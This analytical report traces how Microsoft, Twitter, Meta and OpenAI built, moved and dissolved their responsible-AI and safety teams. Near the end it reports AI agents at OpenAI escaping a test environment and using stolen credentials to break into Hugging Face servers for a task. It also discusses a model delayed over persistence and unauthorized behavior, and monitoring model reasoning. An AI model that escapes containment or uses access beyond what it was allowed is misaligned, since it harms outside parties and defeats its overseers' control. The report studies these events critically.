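Microsoft's case studies include real changes. Before it launched a talking version of its Copilot assistant in 2024, reviewers and engineers tested whether the system could imitate a particular person. The engineers then added a check that blocks any speech that differs too much from the voices on offer. Another team found that a small model called Phi-4 inferred sensitive attributes, such as personality or country of origin, from people's voices in 27 percent of test prompts. Instructing the model not to do this cut the rate to 0.4 percent. Microsoft chose these examples, and both fixes were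 minor compared with canceling a feature.

Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy, introduced in the past year, could cost the company more. It requires teams to keep conversational products from behaving as if they were human and to discourage users from becoming emotionally entangled with them. People may well spend less time with a chatbot that follows this policy. Strict enforcement would be good evidence against the narrowing claim.

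Microsoft laid off 4,800 people, or 2.1 percent of its workforce, in July 2026 (ABC News, *Microsoft is laying off 4,800 workers*, 2026). That October it offered voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees (Deutscher, *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees amid AI investments*, 2026). It is unclear how many of these employees worked on responsible AI. Buyouts are a particular risk for small teams, which can lose their most experienced members even if no executive decided to cut them.

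### Ethicists in the product groups

The usual argument for embedding ethicists is that a small central team can't keep up. Microsoft's numbers support this, since thirty people can't help design 2,500 features a year.

Copilot for Security, an assistant for people who defend computer networks, shows how embedding can work. The product team and its champion realized early that it might count as a sensitive use and sent it to the Office for review. Most AI products should hide malicious code and offensive text, but a security analyst may need to see them, so the reviewers and the team decided to show such material only when the analyst asks for it. A central team might have missed that detail, and the product team alone might not have thought to ask for help.

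But this arrangement depends on someone in the product group speaking up, and many people in Microsoft's responsible AI community have other duties. Montgomery's recording shows how a product organization's priorities change when the chief executive wants something shipped quickly. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft had embedded ethical principles across the company, but this was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the center.

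An employee of the closed team made a different objection, that nobody would now look at the design of AI products as a whole. Embedded staff see only the feature they are working on. The artists' problem, for example, involved OpenAI's training data, its terms of service and Microsoft's prompt box, and no single product group was responsible for all three.

Microsoft hasn't embedded all of its responsible AI work in product teams. Its AI Red Team, which attacks the riskiest models and products before release, works independently of those teams, and the Office still handles sensitive uses centrally. The company evidently agrees that some work needs distance from the people shipping the product, and it kept that distance for testing and formal review but gave it up for design advice.

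### Why the Office survived

Cost explains very little about why Microsoft closed the team. Its seven members were fewer than one in a thousand of the people Microsoft laid off, and within months the company was adding dozens of others to do responsible AI work. Montgomery may have had to cut some jobs, but that doesn't explain why he chose these.

Duplication is a more plausible explanation, but only for the final step. Meyer pointed out that redundant-looking roles are an obvious target during layoffs. By March 2023 former members of Ethics and Society were doing similar work in the product groups, so the remaining seven may well have looked surplus. But Microsoft had created that overlap in October. Before then the Office wrote principles and the team worked out what those principles meant for a particular product. In 2025 the Office started an Emerging Technologies program to give engineers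 early guidance on risks that formal policy doesn't yet cover. That is close to what the former employee said Ethics and Society did, which suggests the work was still needed.

Legal and customer demand explains the Office's growth well, because spending on rules and records is easier to defend when a regulator or buyer will ask to see them. After the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, Microsoft checked its existing products for banned uses such as social scoring and rewrote contracts and sales guidance. In the year to June 2026, it analyzed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws, and nearly 30 percent of Sensitive Uses cases involved systems built for particular customers.

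Legal demand is a weaker explanation for what happened in March 2023, because the AI Act was still a proposal and managers could only have been anticipating it. Customer demand was more established, since Microsoft had been publishing notes for customers on the limits of its AI services from 2019. By 2025 Microsoft was writing that "building trustworthy AI is good for business", citing a survey in which over 75 percent of the companies using responsible AI tools for risk management said the tools had helped with matters such as privacy and reputation. This is weak evidence, because Microsoft sells such tools and the survey bears its name. A better example is the separate switch for turning off web search in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft built in November 2024 after customers asked for it. Customers can get changes that protect them, but the artists in the memo weren't paying customers.

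This demand is also hard to separate from the Office's place in the company. Smith had reasons to want a team that could answer regulators, and he had the rank to protect it. He and Scott co-chair the council that oversees responsible AI across Microsoft. Scott was also one of the two executives whose pressure Montgomery described. A general dislike of ethics can't explain why he backed one kind of responsible AI work while his demand for speed was breaking up another.

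The remaining explanation is friction, and Meyer thought it easy to read the closure as the removal of "bothersome friction" at a time of frantic competition. The Office also causes friction by imposing requirements on hundreds of projects a year, but those requirements are at least predictable, because a manager can look up which uses require a review. No such rule backed an objection to imitating living artists, so a manager could treat it as one more opinion.

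The recording of Montgomery is the only direct evidence of motive, and in it he talks about speed. He didn't complain that the team was obstructing anyone, and its members said they had generally tried to support product development. They believed that leaders had lost interest in long-term thinking as the race with rivals sped up. Montgomery may have wanted ethicists closer to the products so that they could keep up, or he may have wanted fewer people raising problems he had no time to fix. It would help to know whether, that October, he also broke up central teams that had never objected to anything.

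## Twitter and Meta break up their teams

When Microsoft's ethicists objected to a product, the public found out only because employees talked to a reporter. Twitter, by contrast, let its ethicists publish the problems they found in its systems. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, kept its responsible AI team mostly on bias. Twitter and Facebook both made most of their money from advertising, which depended on engagement, meaning how often people visited and how much they clicked, shared and commented. A fix that made the feed less absorbing would therefore cost them money.

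Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team. She joined when Twitter bought her startup, Parity, which advised companies on using AI responsibly. Gizmodo (2022) reported that Twitter formed the team in the months after Gebru's departure from Google and sought out known critics of big technology companies. When Twitter announced its wider responsible machine learning program in April 2021, it made a modest business case, saying it would use what it learned "to build a better product".

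### The image crop and the bias bounty

In 2018 Twitter began using a model to crop photos to fit people's timelines. The model had learned from recordings of where people look in pictures. It gave each part of a photo a "saliency" score, an estimate of how likely people were to look there first, and the software centered the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 users began posting photos of two people in which the crop showed the white face and cut out the Black one. Twitter had tested the model for bias before launching it but hadn't published the tests, an omission it called "an oversight" in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*.

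Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, ran a larger test using photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that records people's gender and ethnic group. They sorted the photos into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. To compare two groups, they picked a random photo from each, joined the photos side by side and noted which one contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. A model with no bias would pick each group about half the time.

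| Comparison | Group the model favored | Share of pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

Some users had complained that the crop favored men, but the test found that it favored women. Others had complained that it focused on women's bodies. Yee and her colleagues checked 100 photos of each sex and found that at most three crops per sex missed the head, usually because the model had picked out something like the number on a sports jersey.

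The racial gap was real but depended on how the researchers scored the photos. When they scored each photo separately and then compared the scores, the gap between white and Black women shrank, and the model now favored Black men over white men. They suspected that the model responded to contrast, since lighter skin stands out against the dark backgrounds in many of the photos, but they called this speculative.

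They recommended removing the crop anyway. Even a model that treated every group equally would take the choice away from the person posting the photo. It would also always pick the highest-scoring point, even if two faces scored almost the same, so it would cut the same person out of a popular picture every time someone shared it. Twitter agreed, concluding in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) that cropping "is a decision best made by people", and began showing ordinary photos in full in its phone apps.

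Twitter's team got the company to change a product used by millions of people. The change was an easy one for Twitter to accept, because users had liked the uncropped photos in a trial and the company didn't have to alter how it ranked posts.

Chowdhury then invited outsiders to look for more. Technology companies have long paid "bug bounties" to people who report security holes, and she wanted to do the same for bias. Parag Agrawal, Twitter's chief technology officer, approved the idea, according to Tech Brew (2021). The contest began on July 30, 2021 and was part of DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference. Twitter shared the cropping model and its code and offered $7,000 in prizes.

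Bogdan Kulynych won the contest's top prize of $3,500 for showing that Twitter's cropping model favored faces that were slim, young and smooth-skinned, with light or warm skin and stereotypically feminine features. Other winners found that the model was biased against people with white or gray hair and favored English over Arabic writing in images. Twitter had already stopped using it to crop most photos, so the company risked little more than mild embarrassment.

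### A feed that favored the right

The team's study of political posts was riskier, because it concerned the feed itself. Twitter originally showed people the newest posts from accounts they followed. When it began ranking posts by predicted relevance in 2016, it left a random 1 percent of users on the old chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed.

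For each party, they calculated the share of people in each group who had seen its posts. They divided the share for the ranked feed by the share for the chronological feed and subtracted one. A result of 0 percent means that ranking made no difference, and 100 percent means that it doubled the party's audience.

They applied this to 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, using posts from April to August 2020. In every country except Germany, ranking boosted the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where the boost was 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals. For every 100 people who would have seen the Conservatives' posts in a chronological feed, about 267 saw them in a ranked one. In Britain the figures were 176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour.

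The pattern disappeared when Huszár and his colleagues looked at politicians individually, since a politician's party did not predict how much of a boost he or she got. Both results can be true because a party's total audience depends on how much its members' audiences overlap. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less of a boost than moderate ones. People in the control group had chronological feeds but still saw posts that others had found through ranking and shared, which probably made the measured effects smaller than the real ones.

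Nobody at Twitter could say why the right did better. In Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, which is based on an interview with Chowdhury and her product lead, Jutta Williams, one suggestion was that right-wing politicians might write posts that attract more comments, which the ranking then rewards. If so, it isn't obvious what Twitter should have done, because any remedy would have meant changing the ranking that kept people on the site. The team had removed a harm that was cheap to fix, but it had only measured this one and published the result.

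### The new owner

Twitter won much praise for its openness. Platformer contrasted the company with Google, where Gebru had just been forced out, and with Facebook, where the whistleblower Frances Haugen had leaked internal research. Platformer predicted that this work would make Twitter stronger and more valuable in the long run, but also warned that any executive could easily argue against it and that teams like Chowdhury's were "fragile".

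Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022. Members of the team had expected him to cut it and had hurried to publish their remaining studies first. "We can stick a flag in the ground and say it exists," one of them told Wired. About a week after the takeover, Twitter laid off all but one member of the team and eliminated its human rights team.

Twitter was cutting about half of its 7,500 employees at the time, so losing nearly a whole team is weaker evidence of a deliberate choice than it was at Twitch, which kept most of its staff. Musk wanted drastic savings, and a company cutting that fast may well remove entire teams because doing so is quicker than judging people individually.

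But Musk's opinions probably mattered too. Chowdhury, quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023), said people mistook ethics teams for part of a "woke liberal agenda" instead of seeing them as scientists. Musk had complained that Twitter leaned left, but the team's best-known study found that Twitter's feed boosted the right more than the left. There is no evidence that he cut the team because of the study, but he was unlikely to see it as a selling point.

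The team's good reputation didn't protect it because that reputation was mostly among researchers and journalists, who didn't pay Twitter. Users might have trusted the site more, but few would have joined it because of a study of photo cropping. So the team depended on executives who valued the praise or the research for its own sake. Agrawal, who had approved the bounty, was chief executive by 2022, but Musk fired him immediately after taking over.

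Twitter's cut may have strengthened the business case for responsible AI at other companies. Triveni Gandhi, the responsible AI lead at Dataiku, told VentureBeat that she had first worried her clients would decide they didn't need responsible AI either, but they wanted to do better than Twitter. Dataiku sells AI software to businesses, which have more reason than Twitter's users to ask how a system works before they buy it.

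### How Facebook's team came to work on bias

In April 2018, just after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start a team to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. Quiñonero had built some of Facebook's first systems for showing people the ads and posts they were most likely to click. His team, at first called the Society and AI Lab, had five members. In 2020 it merged with a group working on data privacy and became Responsible AI.

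In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, an MIT Technology Review investigation, Hao (2021) described how the team's work narrowed. Its early ideas were broad, and one was to detect comments expressing extreme views and hide them unless a reader clicked to see them. Members hoped to eventually review AI projects across the company and stop those that broke their guidelines. But they got few resources, and former employees said it was hard to win support for work that didn't help Facebook grow.

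Other people at Facebook had already found that such work could hurt growth. According to a 2016 internal presentation, the company's recommendation tools were responsible for 64 percent of the times people joined extremist groups. In 2017 Chris Cox, the chief product officer, set up a task force on polarization, which concluded that reducing it would mean losing some engagement. The task force described some of its proposals as "antigrowth". Facebook dropped most of them, and the task force disbanded.

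In August 2018, President Trump and other Republicans accused Facebook of suppressing conservatives. Three weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since the team's creation and asked what he had learned about bias in AI. According to Hao, bias was the team's top priority by the end of the meeting. Quiñonero also got more money and staff.

Hao argued that Facebook's leaders favored this work because it protected growth. Measuring bias helped them answer the Republicans and prepare for laws against algorithmic discrimination, which Schroepfer expected Congress to pass soon. It also left the feed as engaging as before, whereas reducing polarization or misinformation would have meant showing people fewer of the posts that held their attention. Hao found no team at Facebook with a mandate to change the recommendation systems to limit misinformation. The company employed many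 people to remove or demote bad posts, but the feed kept promoting new ones.

A former Facebook researcher told Hao that his team had found that users who posted gloomy material could end up seeing more and more of it, and had proposed showing them less. He said leaders hesitated because engagement would fall, but strongly backed a tool for detecting people about to livestream their own suicide, which did not change how posts were ranked. The researcher thought the tool was unlikely to work and called it "more of a PR stunt". Facebook said the tool had identified people at risk, but published no figures on its accuracy. A spokesperson said she could find no record of the proposal about gloomy posts.

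Even the work on bias had limited influence. The team built Fairness Flow, a tool that let engineers compare a model's accuracy across groups, such as speakers with different accents in speech recognition. Product teams didn't have to use it, and their pay still depended on engagement and growth.

Facebook's policy staff also defined fairness differently from the responsible AI team. Suppose that one political side posts 300 false stories and the other posts 100, and that a model catches half of each. It flags 150 posts from one side and 50 from the other. Under the responsible AI team's guidelines this is fair, because the model treats false stories alike whoever posts them. According to Hao, members of the policy team under Joel Kaplan, a vice president and Facebook's most senior Republican, objected when a model affected conservatives more than liberals. To affect both sides equally in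 this example, the model would have to let another 100 false stories through. A former researcher said the policy team had blocked a medical misinformation detector for a similar reason. A Facebook spokesperson denied any such pattern.

Facebook disputed Hao's account of its motives. A spokesperson said the company had built the responsible AI team "because it was the right thing to do", and that work on misinformation belonged to the teams with the relevant expertise. Quiñonero also said his team couldn't study everything. But Schroepfer had told Hao earlier that a central team was the best way to make quick progress on an important and poorly defined problem, and misinformation was surely such a problem.

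In 2018 researchers everywhere were studying algorithmic bias, and one of the team's founding members had brought an early version of the bias tool with her, so the team might well have spent much of its time on bias even if left entirely to itself. But researchers' interest in bias doesn't explain why the money arrived after Zuckerberg's meeting, or why so little of it went to the problems Facebook was most notorious for. Chowdhury, who hadn't yet joined Twitter, read the team's documents for Hao and was surprised by the same omission.

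Hao's story supports both the narrowing claim and the protection claim. The team struggled while its mandate was wide and grew once it had a purpose that executives thought would keep the company out of trouble. Facebook did face trouble over discrimination, as the US housing department had accused it of letting its algorithms show housing ads according to race. In 2022 Meta settled the resulting lawsuit and agreed to build a system to reduce racial differences in who saw the ads. The system was worth building even if legal pressure was the reason for it.

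### Meta dissolves two teams

Facebook had a separate Responsible Innovation team with a broader job. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, founded it in 2018 to help product teams find potential harms to society in anything they built. It had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethicists. For example, PC Gamer, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the team advised Facebook Dating against letting people filter potential partners by race.

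In September 2022 the Journal reported that Meta had disbanded the team. Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its share price had dropped by more than half that year, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). Most members would move to other jobs at Meta, but the company didn't guarantee jobs for all of them. Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals. According to IT World Canada, it also said that teams dedicated to particular issues would be a better use of its resources.

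Zvika Krieger, who led Meta's Responsible Innovation team until earlier in 2022, told Vanham, Meyer and Murray (2022), in *After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies, including Warby Parker*, that a company sets "a higher bar" for how much impact such teams must have when money is tight. He said Meta still had thousands of people working on privacy, hate speech and misinformation because "no one wants to be on a platform with toxic speech". A team that removes abuse can count the posts it took down and argue that users would otherwise leave. The Responsible Innovation team's successes were features that Meta never launched, so it had no similar count of the harm it prevented.

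Meta's Responsible AI team lasted longer. In June 2022 Meta broke up its central AI organization and moved most of the engineers who applied AI to its products into product engineering (Meta, 2022). It put Responsible AI in a team called Social Impact. Meta laid off some of the Responsible AI staff in 2023 and split up the rest that November, sending most to its generative AI group, which built chatbots and image generators, and the others to AI infrastructure. According to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*, a Meta spokesman said the changes would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs" and that the staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

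That promise is hard to check. Meta's new risks were in generative AI, so the move put these people close to the work that most needed them, but it also put them under managers whose job was to catch up with OpenAI and Google. In May 2025 Meta divided its AI organization again to try to develop products faster, as Axios reported in *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Nobody lost a job in that reorganization, but by then the former responsible AI staff would have been hard to track.

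Meta also cut people whose commercial value was easier to demonstrate. Its November 2022 layoffs included an entire team of about 50 machine learning researchers called Probability. According to VentureBeat, they worked on subjects such as ranking, chip design and making models more efficient, and outsiders regarded them as exceptionally good. Their dismissal is some of the best evidence for the no-difference claim at Meta, because it suggests that a better business case might not have saved the ethicists either.

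### Software takes over the risk reviews

Meta still reviewed new products after dissolving these teams. Separate staff checked new features for risks to privacy, children and what Meta calls integrity, which covers violent content and falsehoods. Product teams couldn't launch an update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it.

In 2025 Meta began automating its risk assessments. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, reported for NPR from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of them. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, and in most cases an AI system would immediately identify the project's risks and list what the team had to do about them. The team would then confirm itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new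 kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and was auditing the results. But the internal documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and integrity. Krieger didn't object to automating some of the work, but pointed out that product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch. He said some past self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

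Microsoft also uses a questionnaire and software to assign requirements. Reviewers who no longer have to read hundreds of trivial changes have more time for the serious ones, but a risky change may be mistaken for a trivial one. A product team that hasn't noticed a risk won't mention it in the questionnaire or ask for a human review. Reviewers catch such risks by asking questions the team hadn't thought of.

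The law seems to have kept Meta's product reviews in place, but not the human reviewers. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* reports that a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires Meta to review products for privacy risks, and that Meta told reporters it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy program. Meta evidently believes it can meet that obligation with far less human judgment. The internal documents described an exception for the European Union, where staff in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and user data. The EU's Digital Services Act makes large platforms responsible for policing harmful content, so mistakes there could be more expensive.

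One former employee told Allyn and Bond that the plan "almost seems self-defeating", since outsiders examine every Meta launch and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously. That is a business reason for careful review, and Meta's own experience supported it. The company had paid a $5 billion fine after Cambridge Analytica but still decided that speed was worth the risk.

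Meta laid off another 10 percent of its employees in 2026. On the day of the layoffs, Joshua Saxe, who had worked on AI security and content moderation there until February, published *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)*. He was proud of his work but embarrassed by incentives that pushed staff to keep people scrolling through Instagram videos. Many of the colleagues he most admired had left for Anthropic. It is unclear how many of the people laid off worked on responsible AI, or whether software now handles 90 percent of the risk reviews.

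### Whether a narrower job lasted longer

Facebook's responsible AI team lasted about five and a half years and Twitter's about two. The gap doesn't mean much, because Twitter changed hands while Zuckerberg has run Meta throughout. Twitter's team had been gaining freedom and attention under the previous management and might have lasted for years.

Meta's two teams make a better comparison because both began in 2018, under the same chief executive, and faced the same fall in revenue. Responsible Innovation, which could question anything about a product, closed in 2022. Responsible AI, which worked more narrowly on bias, lasted about 14 months longer, and most of its remaining members moved together into a growing part of the company. The narrower remit may have helped the team last longer. But its members also had technical skills that the generative AI group wanted, and those skills might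 have saved their jobs whatever they had worked on.

Meta's team used its extra time to build a bias tool that product teams were free to ignore, and it never got the power to stop a project that its founders had hoped for. Twitter's team had less time but got rid of the crop and left methods that other people could use. Outside researchers kept studying the feed after the layoffs. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared volunteers' ranked and chronological timelines and found that ranking boosted Musk's account far more than any other. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) adapted the measure that Huszár and his colleagues had devised and applied it to fake accounts during the 2024 US election. It found that an account following just a few partisan users soon got recommendations full of like-minded ones. Neither group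 of researchers had access to a randomized control group of two million people or to colleagues who could change the ranking.

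## OpenAI and its repeated reorganizations of safety work

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab that wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the work people do, to benefit everyone. Safety was part of its pitch to researchers and donors years before it had a product, whereas Twitter and Meta added ethics teams to established advertising businesses. Yet OpenAI's safety teams have been just as short-lived. It closed three between May 2024 and early 2026, and it disputes a report that it closed a fourth.

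| Team | Job | Lifespan | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI systems smarter than people | July 2023 to May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Until October 2024 | Economic research to the chief economist, the rest to other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promote the company's mission | September 2024 to early 2026 | Seven employees to other teams |
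| Preparedness | Test models for catastrophic risks and plan safeguards | October 2023 to July 2026, or still running | Leaders for separate subjects, under the head of safety |

### A fifth of the computing power

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led Superalignment with Jan Leike. Alignment means making an AI system do what its makers intend. Much of it relies on people judging a model's answers, which stops working once the answers are too complicated for them to judge. The team's best-known experiment imitated that situation by using a weaker model in place of the human judges. GPT-2 labeled a set of examples, often wrongly, and the researchers trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 then did much better than GPT-2, but worse than when it was trained on correct answers.

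No customer was asking for the team's work in 2023, so it needed its leaders' support more than most teams did. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 percent of the company's computing power. Lawfare noted that this was not a trivial commitment for a company whose main expense is computing. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, so the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more.

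Leike and Sutskever both left in May 2024. On his way out, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute". Unnamed sources told Fortune that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and had never delivered the 20 percent. If they were right, this was a clear case of decoupling, because the company announced a budget that the team didn't get.

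Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied within days. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes their statement that "we need to keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes". They wrote that they weren't sure when future models would reach OpenAI's safety bar, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. They didn't mention the 20 percent. OpenAI disbanded the team and gave its work to others.

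Other safety staff were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI and only about 16 remained. He didn't think those who left had coordinated and described them as "individually giving up". This is one former employee's estimate and leaves out anyone OpenAI hired to replace them, but a loss of nearly half in a year is large for any research group.

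### Readiness and mission

Miles Brundage, who had earlier led OpenAI's policy research, ran its AGI Readiness team. He resigned in October 2024 and wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, a statement he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find controversial. His team closed as he left. According to Fortune (2024), the team's economic research went to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, but Brundage didn't say where the other staff were going. Fortune also linked his departure to limits on what OpenAI's researchers could publish. A policy researcher who had worked closely with him soon left too and gave the team's closure as one reason.

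The business case for OpenAI's AGI Readiness team was always weak. OpenAI kept the team's research on how AI affects jobs and growth, which is useful to a company that sells AI to employers. A team that may conclude the company isn't ready for its own product is harder to justify to anyone with sales targets.

Altman announced Mission Alignment on September 25, 2024, the day chief technology officer Mira Murati said she was leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company had transferred all seven of the team's employees to other teams by early 2026 and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". Achiam resigned about five months later. Mission Alignment existed to promote the company's stated mission, and OpenAI had a separate head of alignment, Mia Glaese. Some press timelines therefore mislead by calling the team the successor to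 Superalignment, and its closure is weak evidence of how much alignment research OpenAI was doing.

Superalignment and AGI Readiness both closed as soon as their leaders left. This fits the no-difference claim, since a team built around one or two well-known people can collapse when they leave, whatever the company's reason for funding it. But a company that values a team usually hires a new leader, as OpenAI did more than once for Preparedness.

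### Does Preparedness still exist?

The Preparedness team had the best business case of the four, because OpenAI needs the team's tests to release models. Under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in December 2023, the team rated each new model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. The team reported its findings to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, who made recommendations to the company's leaders.

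OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 so that it can relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to say so publicly if it does, and to remain more protective than the rival. The provision is at odds with competing on safety, because a company doing that would see a rival's weaker safeguards as a chance to win customers.

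The Preparedness team changed heads often. Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, moved to other research in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who once ran Facebook's responsible AI team, replaced him and stepped down in spring 2025. OpenAI then said that the leader of the Safety Advisory Group was effectively in charge of governing these risks. Preparedness doesn't seem to have had another dedicated head until Dylan Scandinaro took the job in early 2026.

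In July 2026 OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, put the safety teams under Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over his role as interim head. The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) noted that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader once before in the previous two years. Some commentators suspected that the company was cutting safety work to release products faster, but Gizmodo found no direct evidence of that.

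The same month, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

On August 17 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the company had described the changes as "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public, and Altman had asked employees to drop "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. OpenAI denied the report the next day. A spokesperson said the team still existed and had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget apologized for the first version of its article and wrote that Scandinaro's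 departure as head was the only change.

According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides accept that OpenAI has divided the work by subject among senior staff, but they disagree about whether those people still make up a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report after the denial, and neither side appears to have changed its account since.

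The name matters less than whether anyone below Jain has the job of combining the three leaders' findings. Neither OpenAI nor the newspaper has identified such a person. Jain could do it herself, but she also runs the rest of the company's safety systems. The division has some logic, since the three subjects are the ones OpenAI's revised framework tracks. OpenAI also managed without a dedicated head of Preparedness in 2025.

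OpenAI had strong commercial reasons at the time to show investors a well-staffed team for catastrophic risks. CTech put the possible value of its share offering at $1 trillion, 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company, and the Hugging Face attack was in the news. If OpenAI dissolved the team anyway, a good business case did little to protect it. If it only removed one manager, as it says, then the work that lasted is the work with the best business case, as the protection claim predicts.

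### Inside research or apart from it

Chen justified the July merger by saying he wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". A safety team inside research can change how a model is trained, instead of only asking for filters or a delay when the model is nearly finished. Changing the training may fix a problem more thoroughly and doesn't hold up the release.

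A good example is monitorability, or how easily people can follow what a model is doing and why. Researchers catch some bad behavior by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Whether that reasoning stays readable depends partly on how engineers design the model. Safety staff who are involved when the engineers choose a design might talk them out of a bad one, but those who arrive after training can't do much about it.

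Chen also based his argument on speed. He wrote in his memo, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Every handover between departments takes time, and managers in a hurry are tempted to skip it. Microsoft had made a similar argument for moving its ethicists into product groups.

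The main objection to the merger concerns who can block a launch. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary, traces the reporting line from Jain to Glaese to Chen, whose job is to produce better models. Glaese may well side with a researcher who wants to delay a launch, since she came from alignment, but she also has to meet research goals.

Critics of the Preparedness changes worry that, as Constantin wrote, no single team now sees the whole picture. The Hugging Face attack shows why that could matter. A cybersecurity specialist might test whether a model can break into a server when told to. In the attack, the agents broke in unprompted, as a step in another task, after escaping their test environment. The danger came from the combination of hacking skill, persistence and weak containment, each of which might look tolerable to the specialist responsible for it.

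But the attack happened while Preparedness was, by all accounts, a single team with its own head, so having one team wasn't enough. A better team might have caught the problem, or perhaps nobody inside OpenAI had thought to look for it.

OpenAI could divide the work much as Microsoft did, with safety staff inside research helping to shape models and people outside it reviewing them before release. It already has bodies that could do the reviews, including the Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI said in 2024 would have the power to delay a launch. But these bodies can only act on dangers they are told about, and most of the people who would spot them work for Glaese.

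David Robinson objected to the pace itself, which Chen takes for granted. Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called for the rigor of a nuclear plant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems get more capable. OpenAI replied that it kept improving its safety measures. If Robinson is right, moving safety staff around won't help much unless they also get more time.

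### A delayed launch and three firings

On September 28, 2026, within three months of the merger, OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns from its own researchers. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

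This is good evidence that safety staff can stop a launch under the new structure, even over a trait that customers would probably pay for. But the circumstances made it easier. The Hugging Face attack had shown what a persistent agent could do, other AI companies were also calling for a slower pace, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A second attack would have been a disaster for OpenAI just before a share offering. We can't tell from the delay whether Jain could have stopped the model over a harm less likely to make the news.

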